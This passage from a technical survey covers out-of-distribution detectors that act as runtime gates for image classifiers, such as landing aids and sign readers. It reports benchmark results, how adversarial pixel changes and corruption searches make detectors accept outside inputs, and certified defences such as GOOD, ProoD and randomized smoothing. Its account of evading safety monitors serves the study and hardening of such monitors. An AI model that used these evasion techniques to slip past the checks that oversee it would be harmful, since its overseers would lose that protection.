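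Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder outside set from mislabelled ImageNet images. An earlier project had re-examined the 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a category. Annotators compared each of these with similar ImageNet categories, using reverse image search and a language model's description. They found 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 categories, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled "electric ray". The best detector on EVA02-L accepted 65% of these images, and the lowest rate on any of eight classifiers was 64.4%.

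These images come from the same sources as the insiders, so a detector cannot rely on differences in photographic style. They are also unusually hard, because people had already mistaken each one for a member of an ImageNet category. The 65% was therefore measured on outsiders that closely resemble insiders, not on a typical stream. But a certified domain can have even harder outsiders, such as a runway image taken just beyond the permitted angle.

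### Comparing images with words

A vision-language model learns from images and their captions, and gives an image and a matching text similar vectors. This allows a detector to compare an image with the names of the inside categories and with a list of "negative" names for other things. The strangeness score is the negative names' share of the total similarity:

s(x) = Σ_negative a(x, t) / (Σ_inside a(x, t) + Σ_negative a(x, t)), with a(x, t) = exp(cos(x, t) / 0.01).

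Here cos(x, t) is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for image x and name t. If a negative name's cosine is 0.02 higher than an inside name's, the negative name gets e² (about 7.4) times the inside name's weight.

Results depend heavily on the list of negative names. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on their 655 images. With negative names from a general dictionary, the models accepted an average of 74.6% of the images. The dictionary method picks words far from every inside name, so it probably leaves out the close relatives that these images show. When the researchers instead had a language model list 20 similar things for each ImageNet category, the average fell to 58.6%, and the best model accepted 51.3%. With the correct names of the outsiders as negatives, the average was 13.8%, and the best model accepted 6%.

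No deployed gate would have the complete list of correct names, but a certificate might supply some of them. The developers of a European sign reader could include every Chinese sign among the negatives, but a sign missing from both lists would remain a problem.

*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which improves the choice of negatives in another way, reports an FPR95 of 60.9% on NINCO and 18.2% on Textures. Both EVA02-L and the ConvNeXt-B detector have lower rates on NINCO, so a vision-language model is not always the better choice. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) reports tests of 37 such models, which still had widespread difficulty with unfamiliar concepts.

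### Insiders among the outsiders

Some outside datasets contain images of objects from the inside categories, and a detector that correctly accepts such an image is scored as making a false acceptance. *In or Out?* found that many detectors perform better than researchers had thought once these images are removed. For EVA02-L, the best FPR95 on 11 full outside sets averages about 23%, while on a collection of checked samples from the same sets it is 12.2%. The two figures weight the sets differently, so the gap only roughly indicates how much these images affect the results.

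Checking every image is hard even for experts. The earlier project had marked 474 images as belonging to no ImageNet category, but Rozumnyi and colleagues found a valid ImageNet object in 197 of them. They left out 980 of the 2,597 images because they could not settle on a label. A gate cannot omit ambiguous images this way, because it has to accept or reject every input.

### Tuning on the test outsiders

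A detector with adjustable parameters can learn to recognise a particular outside dataset instead of unfamiliar images in general. Developers who check it on fresh images from the same dataset will not notice the problem. To measure this effect, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted each detector twice, first using outside images from the test dataset and then using outside images only from the benchmark's other datasets. The table shows the average AUC for 11 ImageNet networks and for six architectures trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories.

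| What the developers fit | ImageNet, same outside set | ImageNet, other outside sets | CIFAR-100, same outside set | CIFAR-100, other outside sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| one constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| 13 weights on summary measures | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| a linear score on all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

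On CIFAR-100, the linear score looks like a great improvement but does worse on a new outside set than a score with nothing fitted.

The geometry explains the loss. Let Δ be the difference between the average feature vectors of outsiders and insiders. A linear score fitted to these outsiders points along Δ and separates the two groups by ‖Δ‖, measured relative to the features' spread. A score fitted to other outsiders points at some angle θ to Δ and separates them by only ‖Δ‖ cos θ. The usual check therefore overstates the separation by

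‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ).

At an angle of 60 degrees, half of the apparent separation disappears. This formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.975 with the measured losses across 274 combinations of network and input to the score.

The standard OpenOOD procedure avoids most of this problem by using a separate set of outsiders to choose a detector's constants. Lee and Kang found almost no overstatement when they chose a single constant that way. The warning still applies to more flexible detectors, and to a gate whose developers collected foggy images at one airport and tested it on other images from the same foggy days.

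### What the scores miss

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better formulas cannot fix the standard detectors. Confidence scores measure uncertainty about which training category to choose, and feature distances measure whether the network's features are unusual. Neither determines whether the input came from outside the training distribution. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog "truck", because its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes dogs from vehicles.

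Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the three training classes with an AUC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Detection is also hard when in-domain images are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the 1,000 categories, so low confidence in any single label is reasonable. Confidence scores separated these photographs from out-of-domain images with an AUC of only about 60%. Across 14 networks, confidence scores had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

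To find out how well a better score could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of inputs labelled as inside or outside the domain. Even with the largest network, its AUC on a hard outside set was more than 5 points below 100%. They call this error irreducible for any method based on the features. That claim is too strong, because a nonlinear rule might do better. In Lee and Kang's tests, however, replacing the linear score with a small neural network raised the AUC on the same outside inputs from ImageNet only from 98.9% to 99.1%.

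Choosing the right features matters more. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given outside set, the Mahalanobis score's AUC rose by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others. So the features often contain the information needed to detect outside inputs, but developers don't know which part of it to use until they know what those inputs will be.

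One remedy is to train the classifier with an extra category for inputs outside its domain. Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as in-domain classes, and cups and skyscrapers as out-of-domain examples. The network rejected bottles and cans but often accepted hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

Density models have a different weakness, in that a more accurate model of the inside data can be a worse detector. Suppose insiders are normally distributed with mean 0 and outsiders with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the insiders ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so an insider at −2 gets the same score as an outsider at 2, and the AUC is about 86%. A badly wrong model centred far to the left gives lower density to larger values, and its AUC approaches 92%, the best possible.

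The scores can still work on some inputs from outside the domain. An FPR95 of 1.2% on iNaturalist is a good result, but it gives little reason to expect the same on an untested outside set.

### Fog, blur and other changes to the picture

The standard OpenOOD test contains new kinds of object but no deliberately foggy or blurred pictures. Its "full-spectrum" version adds 10,000 ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, and expects detectors to accept them, because a blurry dog is still a dog and the classifier should recognise it. A gate for a system approved only for clear weather must reject fog, even if the network classifies foggy pictures correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that all current detectors perform poorly on the full-spectrum test, but some of the rejections it penalises would be correct for such a gate.

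Developers often train networks to give the same answer despite blur or noise. Li and colleagues point out that this makes such changes harder to detect from the network's predictions. For example, as a classifier gets better at handling light fog, its confidence is likely to become a weaker sign that fog is present.

Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, count altered pictures as outsiders. Monitizer is a software tool that tunes and compares monitors, and its authors used it to test 19 of them on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The table gives some of the AUC values:

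| Outsiders | GradNorm | Energy | ReAct | Mahalanobis, on a GPU | Mahalanobis, on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits with random noise | 89% | 65% | 56% | 66% | 55% |
| blurred digits | 88% | 64% | 49% | 54% | 55% |
| digits with more contrast | 20% | 41% | 51% | 49% | 46% |
| digits with inverted colours | 0% | 21% | 92% | 100% | 12% |
| Japanese characters | 84% | 82% | 84% | 97% | 50% |

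GradNorm, a score based on gradients, was the best monitor for noise and among the worst for inverted colours. Reversing its score would improve detection of inverted colours but make it fail on noise. The Mahalanobis score detected inverted digits perfectly on a GPU but did much worse than guessing on a CPU, because rounding differences of about a millionth greatly changed the estimated covariance matrix. Anyone approving such a monitor would therefore have to test it on the hardware that will run it.

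Monitizer may cause some of the disagreement between monitors. Energy and the largest logit normally rank inputs almost identically, but their AUC values add up to 99% or 100% for each of the 12 kinds of out-of-distribution input. This suggests that Monitizer reverses the direction of one of the two scores.

Tuning a monitor to detect one kind of out-of-domain input did not make it good at detecting others. Azeem and colleagues tuned four monitors to detect ordinary photographs while accepting at least 70% of clean digits. One of these, which models each neuron's activations with a Gaussian, rejected 99% of photographs but only about 20% of blurred digits, a lower rate than the roughly 29% for clean digits. When they tuned the monitors to detect Japanese characters instead, the energy score did better than the Gaussian monitor on noise, blur and rotation.

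Azeem and colleagues conclude that users must decide which kind of out-of-domain input they want to detect before choosing a monitor. An approval that excludes both fog and blur might need two monitors. However, five monitors that each reject 5% of in-domain inputs can together reject up to 25% of them. Lowering each monitor's in-domain rejection rate to 1% limits the total to 5%, but each monitor then accepts more out-of-domain inputs.

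### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Guérin and colleagues, who want monitors to guard the model scope, tested whether monitors that are good at detecting outside inputs also catch wrong answers. They paired each of three inside datasets with nine outside datasets: three with new kinds of object, three with changes such as blur, and three with adversarial attacks. Testing each pair on two networks gave 54 scenarios.

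They began with an imaginary perfect detector that rejects every input outside the domain and accepts every input inside it. In the scenarios with new kinds of object, it missed a median of more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also makes mistakes on inputs inside the domain. Under the other kinds of shift, it missed a larger share and also rejected many pictures that the network had classified correctly.

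The 7% depends on the mix of test images. If a network classifies 93% of in-domain images correctly, and every image of a new object counts as an error, a perfect domain detector misses 7 of every 107 errors, or about 6.5%, on a test with equal numbers of both. If only one image in a hundred shows a new object, the detector misses about 87% of errors. None of these misses is a false acceptance, because the images are inside the domain.

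Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking changed when they scored the monitors on catching the network's errors instead of out-of-distribution inputs. A box monitor on the network's activations was clearly the most cautious at catching errors, but not at catching out-of-distribution inputs. They set the other five monitors' thresholds to give the best result on the labelled test data, which developers could not do for unknown inputs in use. Building the box monitor without misclassified training images raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no extra false alarms.

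*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same error-based standard, partly because it avoids defining what is out of distribution. But the standard requires the right answer for every test image, so developers cannot use a picture they know was taken in fog until someone labels what it shows. Dario and colleagues keep separate monitors for the design domain, unfamiliar data and errors. For a new kind of object, the error-based and out-of-distribution standards agree, because every answer the classifier can give is wrong. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including out-of-distribution inputs in error-based tests, which they say researchers rarely do.

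## Attack experiments on detectors

In an attack experiment, researchers search for a small change to each image that makes the detector decide wrongly. Benchmarks, by contrast, measure how often a detector accepts unaltered images from outside the certified domain. Several detectors that do very well on benchmarks accept nearly every outside image after this kind of alteration, and a better search could cause more errors than the researchers found.

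### What the attacker changes and knows

An attacker can cause a false acceptance by altering an input that lies outside the certified domain. A detector meant to accept only European road signs might accept a photograph of a Chinese one after changes too slight for a person to notice. An attacker can also alter an input inside the domain so that the detector rejects it, for example to make a landing aid switch off on a clear day.

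Most experiments limit how far each colour value may move. A budget of 8/255 means at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, define the worst-case false-acceptance rate as

W = the average, over outsiders x, of max_δ 1[the gate accepts x + δ],

where δ ranges over all permitted changes and 1[…] equals 1 if the gate accepts and 0 otherwise. An outsider counts against the gate if even one permitted version of it gets through.

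The definition assumes that an input outside the domain remains outside after it is altered. This is true if the domain concerns the scene in front of the camera, but may be false if the domain is a set of pixel values.

Many papers study a different task, in which the detector should flag inputs that were originally inside the domain but have been altered and are now misclassified by the network. Whether a gate should reject these inputs also depends on how the domain is defined. If a certificate covers every image within a distance r of a tested image, changing the tested image by less than r leaves it inside the domain, so rejecting it is a mistake.

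In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker tries to fool the network without knowing that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its developers trained it, but has no copy of the trained detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker has a copy. A claim of soundness under adversarial shift must hold against perfect-knowledge attackers, since anyone who buys the product may be able to extract the detector.

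All these attackers can edit individual pixel values. An attacker who can only paint a sign or shine a light at the camera has less control, so the results below do not estimate how often such physical attacks would work.

### From ten broken detectors to ATOM

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of altered images, taken from seven papers, and evaded all of them. Six were much less effective than researchers had believed, even against an attacker who ignored them. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detectors, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector had learned an extra category for altered handwritten digits, and it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it. An attacker who targeted it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average.

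Those detectors looked for altered insiders. Chen and colleagues showed that detectors of outsiders are just as fragile. They used the small pictures of CIFAR-10 as the inside data and set each threshold to reject 5% of insiders. The table gives the share of outsiders accepted, averaged over six outside datasets:

| Detector | Unaltered | Worst of 75 corrupted versions | Small pixel changes | Corruption and pixel changes |
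|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 50.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 27.0% | 91.9% | 95.1% | 99.9% |
| Outlier Exposure | 3.7% | 56.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| ACET | 12.3% | 66.9% | 74.5% | 96.9% |
| ATOM | 1.7% | 25.3% | 20.6% | 38.9% |

Outlier Exposure trains the network on an additional set of outliers, which are images from outside the training distribution. It was among the best detectors on unaltered images, but small pixel changes to outliers made it accept nearly all of them. ACET and ATOM include altered outliers in training, and ATOM selects those that are hard for the current detector to reject.

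For the corrupted versions, Chen and colleagues applied 15 common corruptions to each outside image at five strengths and kept the version that the detector scored as least anomalous. An attacker could do this knowing only the detector's scores. With CIFAR-100 as the inside data, ATOM accepted 32% of unaltered outside images but 93% after this search. The usual benchmark average can therefore greatly overstate how well a detector rejects outside images, even if the attacker uses only ordinary image corruptions.

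Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, attacked the detectors' own scores with image changes of at most 8/255. Before the attack, a Mahalanobis detector on a vision transformer separated CIFAR-10 from eight outside datasets with an AUC of 99.5%. Altering the outside images reduced this to 49.5%, and altering the CIFAR-10 images reduced it to 13.6%. Altering both, which in effect doubles the allowed change, reduced it to 0.0%, meaning that the detector ranked almost every outside image as less strange than almost every CIFAR-10 image.

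Most of the earlier defences also did worse than guessing when the attack altered both insiders and outsiders. Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed a detector, ATD, which trains on altered insiders and outsiders as well as artificial outsiders. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 94.3% without an attack, 86.2% with altered outsiders, and 69.3% with both altered.

Chen and colleagues measured an AUC of 88.9% for ATOM on altered out-of-domain images, but a retest gave 44.7%. On unaltered images, the AUC was 99.2% in the original test and 98.3% in the retest. The retest used different out-of-domain datasets, so a stronger attack may not explain the whole drop. Still, the original result did not show how ATOM would perform against other attacks.

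### Why a measured rate is only a lower bound

An attack that gets an outsider accepted proves that a permitted change can do this, but if the attack fails, another search might still find such a change. The attack's success rate is therefore a lower bound on W for the tested images. For example, if an attack succeeds on 206 of 1,000 outsiders, W is at least 20.6% for those outsiders and could be as high as 100%.

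A second attack can raise this bound but never lower it. If it also succeeds on 206 outsiders, the combined total is between 206 and 412, depending on how much the two sets overlap. A real attacker could try both attacks on each image, so averaging the two success rates understates the danger. The AUC measured under attack is instead an upper bound on the worst-case AUC.

If a detector accepts none of 3,000 independent natural inputs from outside the certified domain, its false acceptance rate on such inputs can be bounded at about 0.1%. After 3,000 failed attacks, that bound applies only to the attack tested, and testing more images does not extend it to other attacks.

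The choice of target can change the result a great deal. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested OSAD, a defence whose developers had attacked only the classifier. OSAD's detection AUC was 81.3% when the attack targeted the classifier, but 54.4% when it targeted the detector. Carlini and Wagner likewise found that targeting a defence in the most obvious way often made it look much stronger than it was. An upper bound on W requires a proof that covers every permitted change, and such proofs exist only for some specially trained detectors.

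### Recent robust detectors

Work since 2025 has produced detectors that withstand attacks better than ordinary ones, though most are still weak. *Killing It with Zero-Shot* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) introduced ZARND, which adds up the distances between an image's features and those of the nearest stored inside examples, using a network pretrained to resist altered images. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduced ROSS, which runs an existing detector on 25 randomly noised copies of the image and takes the median score. ROSS treats an image as more likely to be inside if its scores are both high and stable.

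| Detector and inside data | Budget | What the attack altered | AUC without attack | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZARND, CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | both sides | 89.7% | 60.6% |
| ZARND, CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | both sides | 88.4% | 60.1% |
| ZARND, head scans | 2/255 | both sides | 89.0% | 75.6% |
| ZARND, factory products | 2/255 | both sides | 71.6% | 28.8% |
| ROSS, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | outsiders | 86.6% | 58.8% |
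| ROSS, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | outsiders | 69.8% | 43.9% |

The budgets and tasks differ, so the results in the table don't show which of the two methods is better. The ZARND tests on CIFAR used one category at a time as the inside data and the others as outside data. The same nearest-neighbour method with an ordinary network had an AUC of 93.9% on CIFAR-10 without an attack and 0.0% under attack, so the robust features help a lot. But ZARND's 60.6% is still close to guessing, and on the factory products it did much worse than guessing.

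Mirzaei and colleagues tested ZARND against an attacker who knew the defence and targeted its distance score. However, they started each search from only one random point, and more starts might have found more input changes that fooled the detector.

The ROSS results are harder to interpret because the attacks targeted the underlying score rather than ROSS itself. With the threshold set to accept 95% of unaltered insiders, ROSS accepted 40% of unaltered CIFAR-10 outsiders and 82% after an attack at 8/255. The detector it was built on accepted 99.6% under attack.

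Stoica and colleagues argue that the plain attack is stronger at their noise level, and report a small test in which an attack on ROSS itself did less damage. That result is weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker who knows about ROSS can still use the plain attack and so cannot be weaker than one who doesn't. The attack on ROSS did less damage because its search did not find the best changes.

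Adding more noise can also make a detector look robust because it already performs badly without an attack. In one version of ROSS, the false-acceptance rate under the heaviest noise barely changed, from 82.1% without an attack to 83.9% with one. Under the lightest noise, it rose from 32.2% to 95.7%. Comparing only these increases would favour the heaviest noise, even though the detector then accepts most outsiders without any attack.

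*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which the attack accounts for every part of the defence, including its random steps. With a budget of 8/255, the AUC was 67.1%, 62.5% and 55.4% on three industrial datasets. In most cases this was 5 to 10 points lower than under a standard attack, but on one dataset the stricter attack reduced the AUC slightly less than the standard one.

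Two papers from late 2026 return to detecting in-domain inputs that an attacker has altered. One, *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026), combines three measures: the overall strength of a network's outputs, how close its answer is to changing, and whether the answer stays the same when the image is flipped or cropped. Against ten attacks that targeted the network without trying to evade the detector, TriScore had a higher average AUC than 15 other detectors, but still only 62% to 72%, depending on the network.

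They then let the attacker target TriScore, with its threshold set to reject 5% of insiders. Between 86% and 99% of images were both misread by the network and missed by TriScore, compared with 16% to 77% when the attacker did not know about the detector. Gursoy and Mansard say that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about it.

Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, report much higher numbers for a detector that monitors CLIP, a vision-language model. It caught 99.97% of successful attacks with a budget of 3/255 and raised only 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. However, the attacks targeted CLIP's answers, not the detector. Detection rates can also vary with the kind of attack. The strongest rival caught 95.6% of one kind but 59.1% of another, although VoteAlign stayed above 99% on all five kinds tested. These results are useful against attackers unaware of the detector,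 but the digit detector that Carlini and Wagner broke had also caught 98.5% of such attacks.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to judge such claims without running a new attack. Its argument concerns a network that either classifies an image or rejects it. The network is robust on an image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every altered version of x within ε.

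From this network, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original network on x̂. If it names a category, give that answer.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and give that image's category.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the network accepts x̂, its answer is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because the original x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the network accepts it. The search may find a different image x′, but

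d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so the network must name the right category for x′ too. The new classifier is therefore right wherever the original network was robust. An error-correcting code works in a similar way, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search makes the classifier impractically slow for a deep network, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr also proves the converse, that one can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a slow detector robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently.

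Claims of large gains in detection therefore imply large gains in classification, where researchers have much more experience with strong attacks. One detector for CIFAR-10 reportedly withstood changes of up to 2.9 in straight-line distance on 75% of images. That would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, when the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. Most of the developers had not tested their detectors against an attacker who knew the defence, and later attacks broke many of them.

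The same check gives a reason to doubt that VoteAlign would withstand an informed attacker. CLIP classified at least 3,066 of 5,000 test images correctly before an attack changed its answer, and VoteAlign missed only about one of those attacks. If it did as well against every change up to 3/255, Tramèr's construction would give a classifier with at least 61% accuracy at 1.5/255. The specially trained classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 55% accuracy at 1/255. Newer classifiers may do better, but VoteAlign monitors an ordinary CLIP network. Wan and Yang limit their claim to attacks on the classifier.

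Tramèr's theorem leaves open the possibility of large gains, because unlimited computing time might make robust classification easier, although the evidence so far suggests that data is the main constraint. The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure of a sticker or patch's size does not. Proved results fit the theorem closely. One classifier had 39% certified accuracy at 4/255, and a separate detector had 37% at 8/255.

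More importantly for a gate, the theorem is about altered images from categories the network knows. A Chinese sign has no correct label among the European categories, so a network could be robust in Tramèr's sense and still accept every Chinese sign. Conversely, a range check on altitude can be sound even if it detects no altered photographs.

If an insider is within the attacker's budget of an outsider, a gate that uses only the image cannot accept that insider and also reject every altered version of that outsider. A photograph of a cat usually differs from one of a house number by far more than 8 steps per colour value, so a robust gate between the two groups could exist, even though most learned scores fail. Two runway images taken 3.99 and 4.01 degrees from the centreline may differ by less than that, in which case robust training would not help.

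## Certificates computed for trained detectors

Even if one attack on a detector fails, another might succeed, and only a proof can rule that out. For a learned gate, it would have to show that every input the gate accepts lies inside the certified domain. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes this a safety requirement. If an approval excludes snow, for example, the detector must not accept any image of a snowy road. The paper also requires the accepted inputs to lie where the network is certain of its answer, which concerns the model scope. Engineers can check the two requirements separately.

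Cheng and colleagues expect a formal proof to be difficult and propose statistical tests instead. A car maker could first sell the system as a driver aid that owners may use anywhere, collect images for a year, and restrict the domain only when it upgrades the cars to automated driving. The images would then include natural cases from outside the domain. Tests on these images could bound the average false-acceptance rate on ordinary roads, but not the rate under attack.

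The certificates computed so far for trained detectors prove much less than is required. Most cover small regions around particular images outside the domain, and some limit false rejections instead of false acceptances.

### Bounding a score over a small box

Interval bound propagation can prove that a network's output stays below some value for a whole set of inputs, and it takes little computation. It replaces each number in the network with a range and computes the ranges layer by layer.

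Suppose a detector has two inputs and two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and its score is g = h₁ − h₂, with higher scores for more familiar inputs. An outsider at (0.5, 0.4) scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the ranges are:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.7 | 1.1 |
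| h₂ | 0 | 0.3 |
| g | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Because h₂ has a negative weight in the score, the highest g combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂. A gate that accepts only scores above 1.2 therefore provably rejects every altered version of the outsider.

The true maximum is 1.0, at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5. The method's bound of 1.1 combines two values that cannot occur together, since h₁ reaches 1.1 only at (0.6, 0.5), where h₂ is 0.1. With a threshold of 1.05, the gate would still reject every altered version, but the method could not prove it. The gap between the bound and the true maximum tends to grow with each layer, so the bounds for an ordinary deep network are usually useless. Developers therefore train networks specifically to keep the bounds small.

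### Low confidence around each outside image

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, did this in a method called GOOD. Its gate accepts an image if the classifier's confidence, the probability of its top category, is high enough. For each outside training image, interval bound propagation limits how far any category's logit can rise above any other's when each colour value changes by at most ε. If the largest possible difference is d and there are K categories, the confidence is at most

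1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−d)).

With ten categories and d = 1, that is 23%. Training lowers d on outside images while the network learns to classify inside images.

One GOOD network, trained on CIFAR-10, provably gives less than 22.7% confidence to every image within 0.01 of a particular chimpanzee photograph. The lowest possible confidence with ten categories is 10%. Colour values here run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.01 is about two and a half steps on the usual 255-step scale.

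Bitterwolf and colleagues summarised many such bounds in a *guaranteed AUC*, which assigns each outside input the highest confidence that the proof allows. The true worst-case AUC lies between this figure and the AUC measured under attack. The guaranteed AUC was at least 97% on all four outside sets when the inside data were house numbers and changes were limited to 0.03. With handwritten digits inside, letters outside and changes of up to 0.3, the AUC was 99.0% on unaltered letters and 53.8% under attack, but the guaranteed AUC was only 3.3%.

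CIFAR-10 was harder because the outside training images, a collection of 50 million web pictures, included images from some of CIFAR-10's categories. Forcing low confidence around all of them also lowered confidence on CIFAR-10 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore also tried applying the worst-case penalty only to the easiest 80% of outside images in each training batch. This raised the AUC on unaltered CIFAR-100 images from 70.0% to 85.6%, but lowered the guaranteed AUC from 54.2% to 42.3%.

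### A separate discriminator

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided much of this conflict by using two networks. In their method, ProoD, a small discriminator estimates the probability q(x) that an image is an insider, and an ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each category. The combined probability of category y is

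p(y | x) = q(x) · p_classifier(y | x) + (1 − q(x)) / K.

Only the discriminator needs a certificate, so the classifier can be any network. If interval bound propagation shows that the discriminator's output q is at most u around an outside image, the combined confidence there is at most u + (1 − u)/K, even if an attacker has made the classifier completely certain. With K = 10 categories and u = 0.2, the limit is 28%.

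However, the discriminator's training treats insiders and outsiders as equally common, so it tends to give low values of q even to insiders. Meinke and colleagues compensate by multiplying its odds by a constant, about 20 (e³) for CIFAR-10. A bound of u = 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, which the correction raises to about 5 to 1. This makes u 0.83 and raises the limit on the combined confidence from 28% to 85%.

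The table shows their results for outside images changed by up to 0.01. Outlier Exposure has no defence against altered images. They retrained the GOOD network. The animal photographs come from nine groups of ImageNet categories.

| Detector | Inside / outside | AUC: unaltered | AUC: attacked | AUC: guaranteed | FPR95: unaltered | FPR95: attacked | FPR95: guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
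| Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.4% | 100% | 100% |
| GOOD, easiest 80% | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 26.8% | 48.8% | 100% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% | 9.1% | 100% | 100% |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 72.6% | 66.4% | 65.6% | 76.9% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| ProoD | animals / cars | 99.9% | 66.2% | 65.7% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
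| ProoD's discriminator alone | animals / cars | 90.7% | 87.3% | 86.9% | 51.7% | 62.3% | 63.7% |

For ProoD, the attacked and guaranteed AUCs differ by less than one percentage point in these tests, so a better proof technique would hardly improve the guarantee. For GOOD, they differ by 33 points, so its true worst case is much less certain.

The guaranteed FPR95 is the share of outsiders that the gate is not proven to reject when it accepts 95% of insiders. For ProoD it is 100% on nearly every outside set, and Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tested gave useful bounds on this rate.

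### How the guaranteed AUC hides this

The AUC compares insiders and outsiders in pairs, but a gate needs one threshold for all of them. Suppose 60% of insiders have a confidence of 99% and the other 40% have a confidence of 80%. If the proof limits every altered outsider's confidence to 90%, the guaranteed AUC is 60%. But a gate that accepts 95% of insiders must set its threshold at 80% or lower, where the proof does not guarantee that any altered outsider is rejected. A threshold just above 90% would provably reject all altered outsiders, but it would also reject 40% of insiders.

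The contrast is even sharper if every outsider's bound is slightly higher than the confidence of the lowest-scoring 6% of insiders and lower than the confidence of the rest. The guaranteed AUC is then 94%, but the guaranteed FPR95 is still 100%.

ProoD's discriminator, used alone, provides a small guarantee at a usable threshold. It provably rejects at least 36% of the car pictures under every permitted change, though it also accepts about half of the unaltered ones. A gate that accepts an image only when both the discriminator and the combined model accept it would accept at most 63.7% of altered cars and 0.0% of unaltered ones. If each part rejects 5% of in-distribution images, the two together reject at most 10%. This gate makes better use of the certificate than the combined confidence does, but 63.7% is still a very high false-acceptance rate.

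Certificates have an advantage over attacks when testers want to generalise from a sample. If a gate provably rejected every permitted version of 3,000 independent outsiders, the 95% confidence bound of about 0.1% would apply to its worst-case false-acceptance rate. The bound would cover any attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented, but only for the population that supplied the outsiders.

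### Averaging over random noise

Interval bounds become too loose for large networks. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, used a different proof that works with any classifier. It replaces the classifier F with G(x), the average of F's probabilities over many copies of x with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Averaging makes the output change slowly, because two nearby images produce nearly the same collection of noisy copies. Over a straight-line distance r, no probability in G can rise by more than

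√(2/π) · r/σ, or about 0.8 r/σ.

Their theorem applies when the highest probability, p, is more than one half. Within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, no category's probability can exceed

p + √(2/π) Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.12 and p = 0.6, the bound is 0.80 and the distance is 0.03. That distance, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, allows a change of about a seventh of a grey level per value. When p is above about 0.66, the bound exceeds 1 and so excludes nothing.

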